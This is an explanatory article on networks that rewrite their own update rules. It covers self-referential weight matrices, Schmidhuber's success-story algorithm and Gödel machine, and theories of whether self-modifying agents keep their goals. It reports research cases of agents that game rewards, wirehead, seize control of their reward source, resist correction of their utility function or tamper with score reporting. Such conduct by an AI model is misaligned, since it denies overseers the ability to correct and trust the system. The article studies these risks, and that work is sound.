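# Self-Referential Weight Matrices and Nested Learning: Networks That Rewrite Their Own Update Rules

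## What it means for a network to change its own update rule

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its weights. Learning means changing the weights, and the update rule is the procedure that turns an input or an error into a change. For almost every network in use, engineers write the update rule, apply it during training, and turn it off before deployment. Since the early 1990s, a few researchers have built networks that keep changing their weights while they run, including the weights that determine the next change. The best-known modern designs are the self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) of 2022 and HOPE, which Google researchers built in 2025 on a framework they call Nested Learning.

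### Training an ordinary network

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the network answers 2. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. Here it is the squared error, (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so increasing w slightly reduces the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. With more steps, w approaches 3. A large language model is trained through the same steps, with billions of weights and a loss that measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text.

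The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes four stages in the life of a commercial model, which is trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a user's praise in a chat does not change the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember someone is looking up notes in a separate database. Developers freeze the weights because new training tends to overwrite what earlier training stored, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback.

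The rule in this picture ("step against the gradient, times 0.05") sits in the training software. Nothing the network computes can touch it.

### One learning process that trains another

In a harder task, the network sees labeled images of hundreds of unfamiliar handwritten characters, one character at a time, and must name them all afterwards. Plain gradient descent does badly here because learning each new character overwrites what the network learned about the earlier ones.

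One remedy is to train the learning process itself. The inner loop is the learning that happens as the model works through the stream. The outer loop is a slower process that adjusts how the inner loop learns, which the review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as learning about learning. In the one-weight network, for example, the learning rate of 0.05 was a guess. For a learning rate r, the loss after one step is 16 × (1 − 8r)². The slope of that expression at r = 0.05 is −153.6, so a larger r would have done better. One step of gradient descent on r itself, with an outer learning rate of 0.0002, raises r to about 0.081. With this new r, the inner step from the same starting weight, w = 1, gives a loss of about 2.0 instead of 5.76.

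Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, did this at scale with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. They used 963 characters to train the learner and kept 660 back. Each round of their outer loop went as follows:

1. Copy the network that does the labelling, and scramble the output weights for one character so that the copy cannot already know it.
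2. Take 20 gradient steps on 20 images of that character. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure the error on those 20 images plus 64 drawn at random from all the training characters, so that forgetting costs as much attention as failing to learn.
4. Trace that error back through all 20 steps to the weights the copy started from, and adjust them.

The outer loop also trained a second network, which takes each image as input and multiplies the first network's internal features by numbers between 0 and 1. A feature scaled to nearly zero contributes little to the answer and passes little gradient back, so the weights that produce it barely change. The second network thus controls which parts of the first can be overwritten by training on a new character.

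After 20,000 such rounds, the system learned up to 600 new characters in a row over some 9,000 gradient steps, reportedly without catastrophic forgetting. The best earlier method of this type had managed 200. Each round covers only one character because tracing an error back through a 600-character sequence takes too much memory and produces unstable gradients, so the final test sequence is much longer than any used in the outer loop.

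### A matrix that works as a memory

Gradient descent needs an error and a backward pass for every image. A network can learn from a stream with less computation by writing into a matrix as the data arrives.

A two-by-two matrix that starts as all zeros can store associations between keys and values. To store the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), we add their outer product, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. The matrix then has rows (3, 0) and (5, 0). Storing the value (2, −1) under the key (0, 1) in the same way changes the rows to (3, 2) and (5, −1). To read the memory, we multiply the matrix by a query. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 5), (0, 1) returns (2, −1), and (0.5, 0.5) returns (2.5, 2), the average of the two stored values.

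For the stream of characters, the key can come from the image and the value from its label. A new image then supplies the query, and if it resembles a stored image, the memory returns the right label. However, a second value written under an old key is added to the first instead of replacing it. If the memory returns (3, 5) for the key (1, 0), storing (1, 1) under that key makes it return (4, 6). The delta rule fixes this by moving the matrix's output for a key part of the way towards a target.

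*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces memories of this kind to work by Steinbuch in 1961 and Kohonen in 1972. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber added a network that learns, by gradient descent, what to write into another network's weights. The first network's weights are called slow weights, and the weights it writes are called fast weights. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) defines slow weights as those that change only during training, whereas fast weights may change at every step of the sequence. In the example, the grid holds the fast weights, and the slow weights would be whatever turns an image into the key (1, 0).

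### Three degrees of self-change

A running network can change itself to three different degrees, depending on what happens to the update rule.

In the first degree, the weights change but the update rule stays fixed. Dynamic evaluation, an old technique for language models, is a pure example. The model keeps taking gradient steps on the text it processes at test time, using standard hand-written gradient descent.

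In the second, training shapes the rule, which then stays fixed. The gating network of Beaulieu and colleagues belongs here because its weights do not change during the inner loop. An ordinary fast-weight network does too, because its slow weights produce the same key and value when a layer receives the same input at step 10 and at step 10,000.

In the third degree, the update also changes the weights that define the update rule. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) builds a layer from one matrix, which produces the layer's output along with the keys, queries and learning rates used to update the whole matrix. If the layer receives the same input twice, the second key will generally differ from the first, because the first update changed the part of the matrix that computes keys. The matrix also computes the target values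 for each update, using its weights from just before that update. *Nested Learning* (2025) similarly describes a component of HOPE as a sequence model that learns its own update algorithm.

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tried giving the slow weights a programmer of their own. But however many programmers are added, the slowest one still has fixed weights. To end this regress, Irie and colleagues combined the whole stack into one matrix.

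The network changes its own update rule only in a limited sense. Its designers chose the form of the update, an outer product applied through the delta rule, and the function that keeps each learning rate between 0 and 1. Gradient descent set the matrix's starting values. The network determines what to write, under which key and how strongly, but it can only make writes of the chosen form.

A network that changes its own update rule also differs from two things that have been in the news. AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" for models that help to design and build their successors. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. That work produces a new model. Irie and colleagues also use the phrase for their matrix, which can be confusing. The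 "dreaming" that Anthropic described in November 2026 edits text. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) recounts a test in which Claude was playing a Pokémon game and had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Between sessions it checked its notes against the log and corrected the entry, and then it got through a cave where it had previously failed.

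### Goals, stability and what an outsider can check

Four terms matter for the question of what such a network is after, and they are easy to confuse.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process, whose objective may differ from the one it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. The paper illustrates the danger of mesa-optimizers with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards the agent for reaching doors, but an agent that plans its route towards red things earns the same reward. The difference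 shows only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. By this test, rewriting its own weights does not make a network a mesa-optimizer. A matrix that stores labels under keys is doing lookup rather than search. It would qualify if its weights came to carry out a search guided by an objective they represented.

A system is reflectively stable if it keeps pursuing the same goal even when it can change itself. Suppose a chess program can edit its own scoring function, and one possible edit would award points for captured pieces and ignore checkmate. The program will reject this edit if it judges edits by how many games the edited version would win, but it may well accept it if it judges them by how high a score the edited version would report. Irie and colleagues concede that their matrix's changes to itself are not guaranteed to preserve its training objective in the long run.

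Numerical stability concerns only whether repeated updates make the weights grow without bound. In the one-weight network, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8r. At r = 0.05 the factor is 0.6, so the distance shrinks. At r = 0.3 it is −1.4, so w overshoots further every time. A rate that is safe for one input can fail on another. For example, r = 0.125 solves the example in a single step, but if the input is 3 instead of 2, the factor becomes −1.25. Self-referential updates can have the same problem in practice. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts HOPE's self-modifying part to images, reports that the unconstrained update ran into a stability barrier, which a scheme for controlling the step size removed. Numerical stability is separate from whether a network keeps the same goal, since the maze agent could drift from seeking doors to seeking red objects without any weight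 growing large.

An objective is auditable if an outsider can write it down, it is in force while the system runs, and it predicts what the system will do. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has such an objective. The number is on the dial, it governs the boiler, and you can use it to predict that the boiler will fire when the room falls to 17. Trained networks can lose any of these properties separately. A network's training loss is readable, often a single line of mathematics, but as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model's output no longer depends on it once training ends. The red-seeking agent has an objective in force, but it is encoded in weights that nobody can read directly. An observer who watched that agent in red-door mazes and wrote down "goes to doors" would have a readable statement that fits every run so far but wrongly predicts what the agent will do when it meets a blue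 door.

How much a network can change itself matters. Under dynamic evaluation, the prediction loss stays explicit and fixed as the model runs, so the only open question is how well that loss predicts the model's behaviour. A self-referential weight matrix generates its own targets, and its design doesn't specify what those targets should achieve.

### The push for models that learn after release

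For decades this had little practical effect because the models people used stayed frozen. By 2025 the industry was arguing over when that would change. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that the next few years would not solve, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might prove easier than it looks and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In November 2025 Google presented Nested Learning as a way to reduce or avoid catastrophic forgetting. Google Research's *The sleep framework* followed in October 2026 with a method for moving what a model has learned in use into its lasting weights. Viral posts took this for a model that makes itself smarter. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* disputes that,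 noting that the method follows training rules that people wrote, that the experiments used open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and that Google has announced no product. Continual learning is also attracting investment. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person company whose platform retrains models on feedback from customers' own use, raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation.

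Safety testing has relied on models staying fixed after evaluation, so that the public uses the same model a government institute tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that updates on what satisfies its users. People who push back when it refuses a request often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less, though nobody has attacked it, and the test report no longer describes the model in use. The Initiative thinks continual learning in frontier models is still some way off. Its scenario requires only the first degree of self-change, where a tester can at least study the update rule in the laboratory and estimate how far it might change the model. In a self-referential network, the rule may have changed by the time the estimate is ready.

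## 1987–2003: The first self-modifying learners and the checks built around them

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed most of the early learners that change their own update rules, first as a student in Munich and later at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano. Such a learner can also make itself worse, so each design needs a way to evaluate the changes. The designs differ most in what evaluates the changes and how much the learner can influence the evaluation.

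### A thesis about learning to learn

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), argued that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is. Learning takes many strategies, each suited to a particular context. A system should therefore acquire its own strategies and treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The improving could also be improved, without end. Instead of building a separate level for each round of improvement, Schmidhuber proposed applying the first strategies to themselves. To do this, the system must be able to represent, inspect and alter all of its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure must favour useful alterations.

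Schmidhuber drew on EURISKO, a self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat that relied on a person to tell it now and then which concepts were interesting. He also drew on the genetic algorithm, which varies copies of candidate solutions and keeps those that do best. He wrote a small programming language that could extend itself and put it under pressure to organise. He reported that the results contained no concrete case of self-reference and that his computers were clearly too weak to make one likely. The system was judged through selection by its environment, which it could not rewrite.

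### A network that can address its own weights

In the fast-weight networks of 1991, one network learned to change another's weights, but only ordinary gradient descent could change the first network's own. Schmidhuber did not count such a pair as self-referential, and he went on to design a single network that could reach all of its weights. Irie and colleagues date the idea to a report of his from 1992. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), worked out the mathematics. He starts from a recurrent network, in which the activity of the units at one time step feeds into the units at the next, and gives every connection a binary address. Special units then let the network work on itself:

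- The eval units are inputs that carry the network's latest errors, the right answer minus the answer it gave.
- The analysing units are outputs that spell out, one binary digit each, the address of a weight to read.
- The val unit is an input that shows the value of that weight at the next time step.
- The modifying units are outputs that spell out the address of a weight to change.
- The delta unit is an output that sets the size of the change, up or down.

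Suppose addresses have three digits and the weight at address 101 is 0.5. If the analysing units output 1, 0 and 1, the val unit shows 0.5 one step later. If the modifying units then output 1, 0 and 1 while the delta unit outputs −0.2, the weight drops to 0.3.

Real units seldom output exactly 0 or 1, so the network scales each weight change by how closely the output matches that weight's address. Schmidhuber requires only a smooth function that equals 1 at a perfect match and falls quickly towards 0. One such function is e^(−10d), where d is the squared distance between the output and the address. An output of (0.9, 0.1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.02 from address 101, which gives a factor of 0.82, so the weight changes by −0.164 instead of −0.2. The nearest wrong addresses, 001 and 111, are at a squared distance of 0.82, which gives a factor of about 0.0003, so their weights hardly change.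 The function must be smooth because gradient descent depends on how a slight shift in the addressing would alter the final error.

The connections leading into the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change how it selects weights to modify, and can change how it makes that change. Schmidhuber writes that the network can in principle compute any computable function from its own weights and errors to new weights, within the limits of its size and running time.

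An outer loop searches for initial weights that lead the network to use this freedom well. The network starts a sequence with these weights and changes them as it goes. At the end, the training program sums the squared errors over all time steps, computes the gradient of that sum with respect to the initial weights, and moves them slightly against it. The next sequence starts from the adjusted initial weights, so the changes the network made to itself during the previous sequence are lost.

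This training takes a lot of computation and memory because the program must track how every current weight depends on every initial weight. The smallest network of this design with one ordinary input and one ordinary output has 460 connections and nine-digit addresses, and 437 of those connections lead into the units that read and change weights. Its table of dependencies has 460 × 460 = 211,600 entries, and a network with a million connections would need a trillion. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, settings where every small adjustment increases the error although much better settings exist elsewhere.

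*An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993) presents the same design as a thought experiment, meant only to show that such networks are possible, and leaves experiments for the future. Irie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there had been few if any practical studies of such networks. Their own matrix avoids addressing weights individually by changing them all at once through outer products.

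Training evaluates the network's self-changes only by the total error over whole sequences. The network cannot alter this measure, because the correct answers come from outside and the error formula is part of the training program. It can, however, change the connections that lead out of the eval units, and so stop responding to the errors it receives. Nothing checks or reverses individual changes within a sequence, and nothing evaluates the changes after training ends.

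### The success-story algorithm

The 1993 networks learn from sequences with known correct answers. A robot or a game player often gets only occasional rewards as feedback, and it has a single lifetime in which any time spent learning reduces the time left for collecting reward. Schmidhuber's 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* proposed a self-modifying learner for this situation. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) then explained and tested the check on such a learner's changes to itself.

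The learner acts according to a policy, which in their experiments is a table of probabilities from which it draws its next instruction. Some instructions change the table. Before each change, the program saves the old entries on a stack, a pile from which the latest item comes off first. At each evaluation it may also add a checkpoint to the stack, recording the time and the total reward so far. An evaluation goes like this:

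1. If the stack holds no checkpoint, add one and carry on.
2. Otherwise, work out the average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and the average since the checkpoint before it. If there is no earlier checkpoint, use the average since the start of life.
3. If the first average is higher, add a new checkpoint and carry on.
4. If not, use the saved entries to restore the policy as it was at the latest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint and return to step 1.

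Suppose that a learner's total reward is 10 at a checkpoint at time 100, 26 at a second checkpoint at time 160, and 30 at time 200. The learner has earned 30 / 200 = 0.15 per unit of time since the start, 20 / 100 = 0.20 since the first checkpoint and 4 / 40 = 0.10 since the second. Because 0.10 is lower than 0.20, the algorithm undoes every change made after time 160 and deletes the second checkpoint. Because 0.20 is higher than 0.15, it keeps the first checkpoint, then adds a new one at time 200. If the total had not reached 30 until time 300, the averages would have been 0.10, 0.10 and about 0.03. Since a tie counts as a failure, the algorithm would have deleted both checkpoints and returned the policy to its state at time 100.

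Comparing the newest pair is enough, because the older pairs passed when the newest surviving checkpoint went onto the stack, and a faster reward rate since then cannot reverse their order. After each evaluation, every surviving checkpoint therefore marks the start of a period, lasting to the present, in which reward came in faster than before.

The algorithm judges each change from a single observation, the reward since that change, and cannot know what the learner would have earned without it. In the worked case, it undoes the changes made after time 160 even if the task just became harder at that point. A useless change that happens to precede a lucky run of high reward stays until a later evaluation removes it. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this, assuming that whatever has looked useful so far should get another chance. They also note that a learner can satisfy the criterion trivially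 by never changing, and that no success story exists in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

### What the experiments found

Schmidhuber and colleagues first attached the algorithm to a learner whose update rule they had written by hand. The learner uses Levin search, which tries out programs, gives each one running time in proportion to its probability, and doubles the budget when no program succeeds. After a success, a fixed rule raises the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program. The programs steered an agent through a maze of 23 by 23 squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to its left and right were free. The maze had seven goals at increasing distances, and the agent spent ten rounds finding the nearest four, ten finding the nearest five, and so on up to all seven.

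In the first round with all seven goals, Levin search without any learning needed 27.8 million steps. The learning rule cut this to 289,000, and adding the success-story algorithm, which undoes some of the rule's changes, cut it to 230,000. Most of the gain therefore came from the learning rule, but over all 40 rounds the algorithm roughly halved the total, from 1.82 million steps to 873,000.

The algorithm helped more when the learning rate was poorly chosen. The agent solved every task at all 95 rates the researchers tried when it used the algorithm, but only small rates worked without it. After goal 5, for example, the learning rule had tied the policy so closely to the shortest solution for that goal that goal 6 became hard to find. As time passed without reward, the recent average fell, and the algorithm reversed changes until the averages were in order again. This made a jump instruction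 needed for goal 6 more likely. At the end of the run, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

In the second system, the learner changes its own update rule along with the rest of its policy. The policy covers 50 cells, each with probabilities for the codes 0 to 6. Most of the codes stand for arithmetic, copying or jumping back to the start, but one, IncProb, changes the policy. For instance, IncProb(1, 1, 2) raises by 15% the probability that cell 8 (1 × 7 + 1) holds code 2, which means "multiply". If that probability starts at 1/7 (0.143), it rises to about 0.161 after the program rescales the cell's probabilities to add up to 1. The learner draws IncProb and its arguments from the same policy, so one change can make later changes more frequent or direct them at other cells. As with the self-referential weight matrix, people fixed the form of each change,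 and the learner decides where and when to apply it.

The learner had to compute five functions, starting with x + y and ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It earned a reward only when its answer was within 0.0001 of the right one, and harder functions were added gradually as its rewards improved. The researchers estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to solve the last function, but the learner was computing it almost perfectly after about 10⁸. Its most probable program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x and squared three times. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 were still in effect at the end.

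That is a billionfold gain over random search, but random search is a weak baseline, and it was not given the easier functions first. The researchers report no run in which a learner with a fixed update rule went through the same lessons, so the result does not show that changing the rule helped. The learner used IncProb far more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. The researchers take this as a sign that it was adjusting its own learning, but say the extent is difficult to determine.

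In a harder test, two of these learners shared a 600 by 500 pixel world with obstacles. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key to open another door on the way to the goal. The agent that touched the goal earned 5 points and its partner 3. At first a pair reached the goal once in 300,000 cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial had become 60 times shorter (mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, could not solve the task.

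The system evaluates self-changes by reward per unit of time. Code outside the policy counts the reward and makes the comparison, and the learner cannot change either. The learner does influence when the comparison happens, because evaluation waits until it draws an instruction called EndSelfMod. This instruction ends a series of self-changes and, in the general design, also sets how many more rewards must arrive before the evaluation. The learner can therefore delay evaluation, but not forever. No probability in the table may fall below 0.001, so it eventually draws EndSelfMod. The test is a single line of arithmetic that an outsider can read. It shows which changes will survive but not how the surviving program obtains its reward, so a trick that exploits a badly designed reward would pass as easily as a real improvement.

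### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm can evaluate a change only after the learner has used it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about itself.

The starting program has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, building them from axioms, the statements that the machine takes as given:

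- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms state what counts as reward and what each computation or action costs. One might say that the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11.
- Environment axioms state how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as loose as a set of possible probability distributions.
- Initial-state axioms contain the text of the starting program itself. This is not circular, since a program can print its own text.
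- A utility axiom states the goal as a formula, for example the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

The remaining axioms are the standard ones of arithmetic and probability. The search can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording an observed fact about the machine's own memory, so it cannot add an invalid line.

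While it searches, the machine also writes candidate replacement programs. For each one, it tries to prove a target theorem, which states that utility will be higher if a single bit, called switchbit, is 1 rather than 0 at a time slightly in the future. The candidate takes over if the bit is 1; otherwise the old program keeps running and searching. Once the machine has such a proof, a short routine checks that the stated time has not yet passed, sets the bit to 1, waits for that time and hands over control. The candidate may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

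Schmidhuber claims that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal. The argument depends on the 0, which stands for letting the proof searcher continue and make any better rewrite it finds later. Suppose a machine will run for a million steps and earns one point every ten steps, or 100,000 points in all. A candidate rewrite would double its earnings to 200,000 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher, left running, would find a rewrite after 100,000 steps that quadruples the rate of earning, waiting would bring 10,000 points before the switch and 360,000 after it. The claim that switching now is better would then be false, and a machine with true axioms could not prove it. A proof of the target theorem therefore covers every alternative that the search might still find.

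"Optimal" therefore means better than waiting, as measured by the given utility function, for a machine with these axioms and this proof searcher, not the best program that could exist. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. If the axioms about the environment are wrong but consistent, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out.

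The proof search is slow. The initial searcher runs small programs that write proofs, again as in Levin search, with a total running time that doubles with each phase. Suppose the program that finds the proof has a probability of one in 2²⁰, about one in a million, and needs 1,000 steps. It gets enough time only in phase 30, by which point the machine may have run up to two billion steps. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in its order of growth, a standard that ignores constant factors, and the factor here is about a million. He expects the machine to reduce it by finding provable speed-ups to its searcher, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first of them.

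The machine can never make some improvements, however long it searches. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any rewrite whose usefulness cannot be proved. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events, and that some proofs should be easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes, and a machine with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close can prove that it should set out now and plan the route in detail later.

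Schmidhuber also argues that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers often adopt new methods that did well in tests, with no proof that they will keep doing so. The success-story algorithm does much the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test results. Schmidhuber's paper reports no working machine, and its last open question is which theorems to supply as extra axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove them from scratch.

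A Gödel machine judges changes to itself using a utility function and a proof searcher, and it can rewrite both. Schmidhuber argues that it won't simply switch to an easier goal, because it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. In theory, this makes the machine reflectively stable, but it also preserves the goal exactly as written. If the goal is to maximize the sum of reward inputs, then seizing control of whatever produces those inputs counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber himself describes environments in which repeating one pleasurable action forever earns the most reward, and where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

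The guarantee must also hold for changes that the new program makes later. Schmidhuber argues that the first proof already covers them, because utility includes everything that follows from the switch. That proof must therefore show that it is safe to rely on a successor that will act on its own proofs. Since 2013, researchers have studied how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound, and they call the difficulty they found the Löbian obstacle.

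## 2013–2021: Theories of whether a learner that edits itself keeps its goal

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that a program that relies on proof, as the Gödel machine does, has trouble proving that a successor is trustworthy, even when both have the same goal.

### Trusting a successor through proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building other agents very much like themselves, with similar goals. The word "tiling" compares the successive generations of agents to repeated tiles on a floor.

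Imagine a program that runs a greenhouse. Its goal is for the plants to survive the winter, and it acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves this goal. It considers replacing itself with a faster program that has the same goal, axioms and rule about proof. Building the replacement is itself an action, so the old program needs a proof that it serves the goal:

1. The new program will open a valve only if it has proved that opening the valve keeps the plants alive. The same goes for anything else it might do.
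2. The old program cannot check these actions one by one. If it could foresee them all, it would have little use for a cleverer replacement.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the new program proves about an action is true. Because the two programs share their axioms, this is a guarantee about the old program's own proofs: "if I can prove that opening the valve keeps the plants alive, then it does", and likewise for every other action.
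4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The old program can thus get the guarantee about the valve only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. With the guarantee for every action, it could prove that weedkiller keeps the plants alive.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P", and suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". Assume that S is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that S is provable. From S and the fact that S is provable, it can prove P. By the supposition, P is then true. So the system has shown that if S is provable, then P, which is S. It has now proved S, and P follows.

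This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, makes a proof-based agent too cautious. The greenhouse program keeps its goal, but it can't approve a successor whose actions it has not checked. Limits on memory and proof length do not remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, used the term Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor whose actions one cannot predict. In their 2015 report, they argued that a good theory must allow for a successor smarter than its builder. They doubted that real agents would act only on proofs, but considered proof the best model available.

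The simplest remedy is to give the old program an extra axiom stating that everything provable from the new program's axioms is true. But the new program lacks that axiom, so it can approve only a successor with still weaker axioms, and each generation is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a set strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their paper, suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a program that edits itself, this could mean making parts of its code off limits.

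Other researchers changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like S, and proposes two that stay consistent. These logics model rational reasoners, and an engineer would still have to build an agent that reasons in one of them.

Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as the philosopher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to prove results about agents that maximise expected utility, the average score they expect from a choice. In one design, the agent picks a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, in advance. For any policy in which the agent changes itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the change. If the score depends only on outward behaviour,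 the two policies score the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

In one design, a single calculation settles everything beforehand, so no version of the agent ever has to trust another. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. In a second design, the agent decides one situation at a time, which can lead it to a worse result than it could have reached. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets $5 instead of $10. To prove their theorem, Demski and colleagues had to assume such cases away, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for weaker assumptions, one of which has the agent rely on its own later choices. A follow-up, *Tiling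 Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to be slightly wrong about those choices. The error carries over into the final guarantee without growing, but the guarantee is complete only if learning shrinks the error to zero for every possible self-change.

Some builders use statistical tests instead of proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change passes a test with a fixed error budget. The large model at its core stays frozen, and changes affect only a small adapter and the surrounding software. Testing avoids the need for the system to prove its own reasoning sound, but it can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

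### Which agents would rewrite their own goal

In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They assume an agent that calculates expected utility perfectly and knows what every change to itself would do, so it does not have to prove anything about a change before making it.

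At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and can also select a new policy or utility function for the next step. The utility function gives each moment a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point one step from now is worth 0.9 points today, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The largest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

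Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future, and the paper defines three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
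- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing the moves.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the changed agent will be choosing the moves.

Suppose that serious play earns 0.5 points per step, and that an agent that no longer cares about chess would earn 0.1 per step from the next step on. The agents then value the two options like this:

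| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it with "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gets the maximum score whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between harmless and disastrous changes.

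For the realistic agent, the paper proves that every future version acts as well as the original would have, as judged by the original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The agent's beliefs give every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse after any of them has a lower expected score, and a perfect maximiser will not choose it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had an earlier result for agents that change themselves only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties at random.

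The theorem depends heavily on its definition of a realistic agent, which makes demanding assumptions. Everitt and colleagues list ways that even an agent meeting these assumptions can cause trouble. If its designers wrote the utility function badly, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If they meant it to learn its goal over time, it may edit itself to stop learning. It may also switch off deliberate exploration, because exploring tends to lower its expected score. And the theorem covers only the utility function, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. A fixed goal also doesn't guarantee good results if it was only a stand-in for what people wanted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a case in which the true score falls because of this gap, although the system never changes its goal.

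### How small errors grow over successive changes

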